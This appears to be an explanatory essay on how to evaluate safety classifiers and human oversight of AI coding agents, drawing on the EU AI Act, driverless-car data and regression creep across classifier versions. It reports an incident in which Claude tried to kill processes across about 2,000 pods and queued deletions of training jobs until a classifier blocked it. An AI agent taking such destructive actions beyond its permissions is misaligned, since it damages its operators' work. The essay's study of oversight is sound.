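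Driving has a version of the fourth comparator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the stronger comparator hardly changed the result. Nobody has yet shown whether comparing classifiers with redesigned prompts would also make so little difference.

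### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

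Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and a year later to AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company needs to check which timetable covers its system.

Article 14 probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent, because the listed uses are in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. It could cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

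Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a permission prompt isn't necessary. Having one isn't enough either, because the oversight is hard to call effective if the people answering the prompt approve most dangerous actions. A classifier can't fulfil the duty alone, because the overseers have to be people. A company could instead appoint someone who regularly examines what the classifier allowed and has the power to stop the agent.

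Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) argues that duties like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can point to its human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm works. When something goes wrong, the overseer may also take the blame. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit both to public review.

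Green's argument applies to people who approve actions out of habit, and equally to a manager who is nominally responsible for a classifier but never looks at its decisions. Public review would be excessive for most shell commands because they don't determine anyone's rights, unlike the government decisions Green studied. His demand for evidence is more widely useful, since it would stop a company from counting any reviewer as a safeguard without measuring what that reviewer catches.

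### What happens once few people review by hand?

Changing the default also changes the baseline. Suppose that 50 careful reviewers and 50 habitual approvers use prompts, and both groups face the same number of dangerous actions. With the catch rates from the running example, they catch 55% of those actions on average. After the default changes, 40 of the careful reviewers keep their prompts, but only five of the habitual approvers do. The remaining manual users catch 86%, slightly more than the classifier's 85%. A company that looked only at current manual users would conclude that manual review had become safer than the classifier, although no reviewer had improved.

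Human review could also get worse, since people who seldom review commands may lose the skill and new developers may never acquire it. A classifier compared with these reviewers would then look better every year even if it had not improved.

Test cases may also become scarcer. Anthropic collected some of its real cases of agents overreaching when employees refused an action, but its staff now use auto mode by default and have fewer chances to refuse.

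A company might compare each new classifier with the previous one. This helps catch sudden failures, but small losses can accumulate. If the company allows each version to miss up to 20% more than the last, a miss rate of 15% can reach 37% after five releases. Medical statisticians call this problem *biocreep*, in which a series of treatments, each judged not much worse than the one before, ends up much worse than the original.

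A company can avoid this by keeping a fixed point of comparison. It could pay a small group of careful reviewers to judge a random sample of actions every few months, and retest old classifiers on the same sample. Waymo's driver model serves a similar purpose, but Olleja and colleagues' results show why a model of a careful person needs to be checked against real people.

Eventually, the natural comparator may be a person who does the work rather than one who approves an agent's actions, just as we compare driverless taxis with human drivers. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will one day deserve the same permissions as employees. To test whether they do, a company would need to know how often its employees delete the wrong branch or expose a password when they type the commands themselves, and how much damage those mistakes cause.

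### Matching comparators to decisions

Unattended runs need a separate comparison because nobody is there to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs without an interface for asking the user, it ends the run after too many blocked actions. The classifier is clearly better than no check, but the user could instead keep the agent in a sandbox and leave any request to go beyond it until morning. She may lose a night's work on some tasks, but the sandbox limits what the agent can damage while she is asleep.

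That damage could be large. In one incident at Anthropic, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier stopped it. Without permission to touch those jobs, Claude would have failed even if the classifier had missed the attempt.

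Careful review is more practical for changes to production infrastructure than for everyday coding, because these changes are a small part of most developers' work and a company usually employs someone who knows the system. The table lists a comparator for each decision, including whether to release a new version of a classifier.

| Decision | Comparator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which setting should new users get? | Ordinary users with the current prompts, and redesigned prompts once tests show that they work | The default replaces what these users do now, and delay leaves them with weaker protection |
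| Should an agent run unattended? | A sandboxed run that holds risky requests until someone returns | Nobody can answer prompts, and a long run gives the agent more chances to do harm |
| Who should approve changes to production infrastructure? | A careful reviewer who knows the system | Mistakes are costly and affect other people, and there are few enough changes to read |
| Does the oversight meet a legal duty? | A trained person with the time and authority to intervene | The EU's standard is effective oversight, which a record of clicks can't establish |
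| Should a new classifier replace the old one? | Careful reviewers and earlier versions, all judging the same sample | Comparing it only with the latest version would let small losses accumulate |
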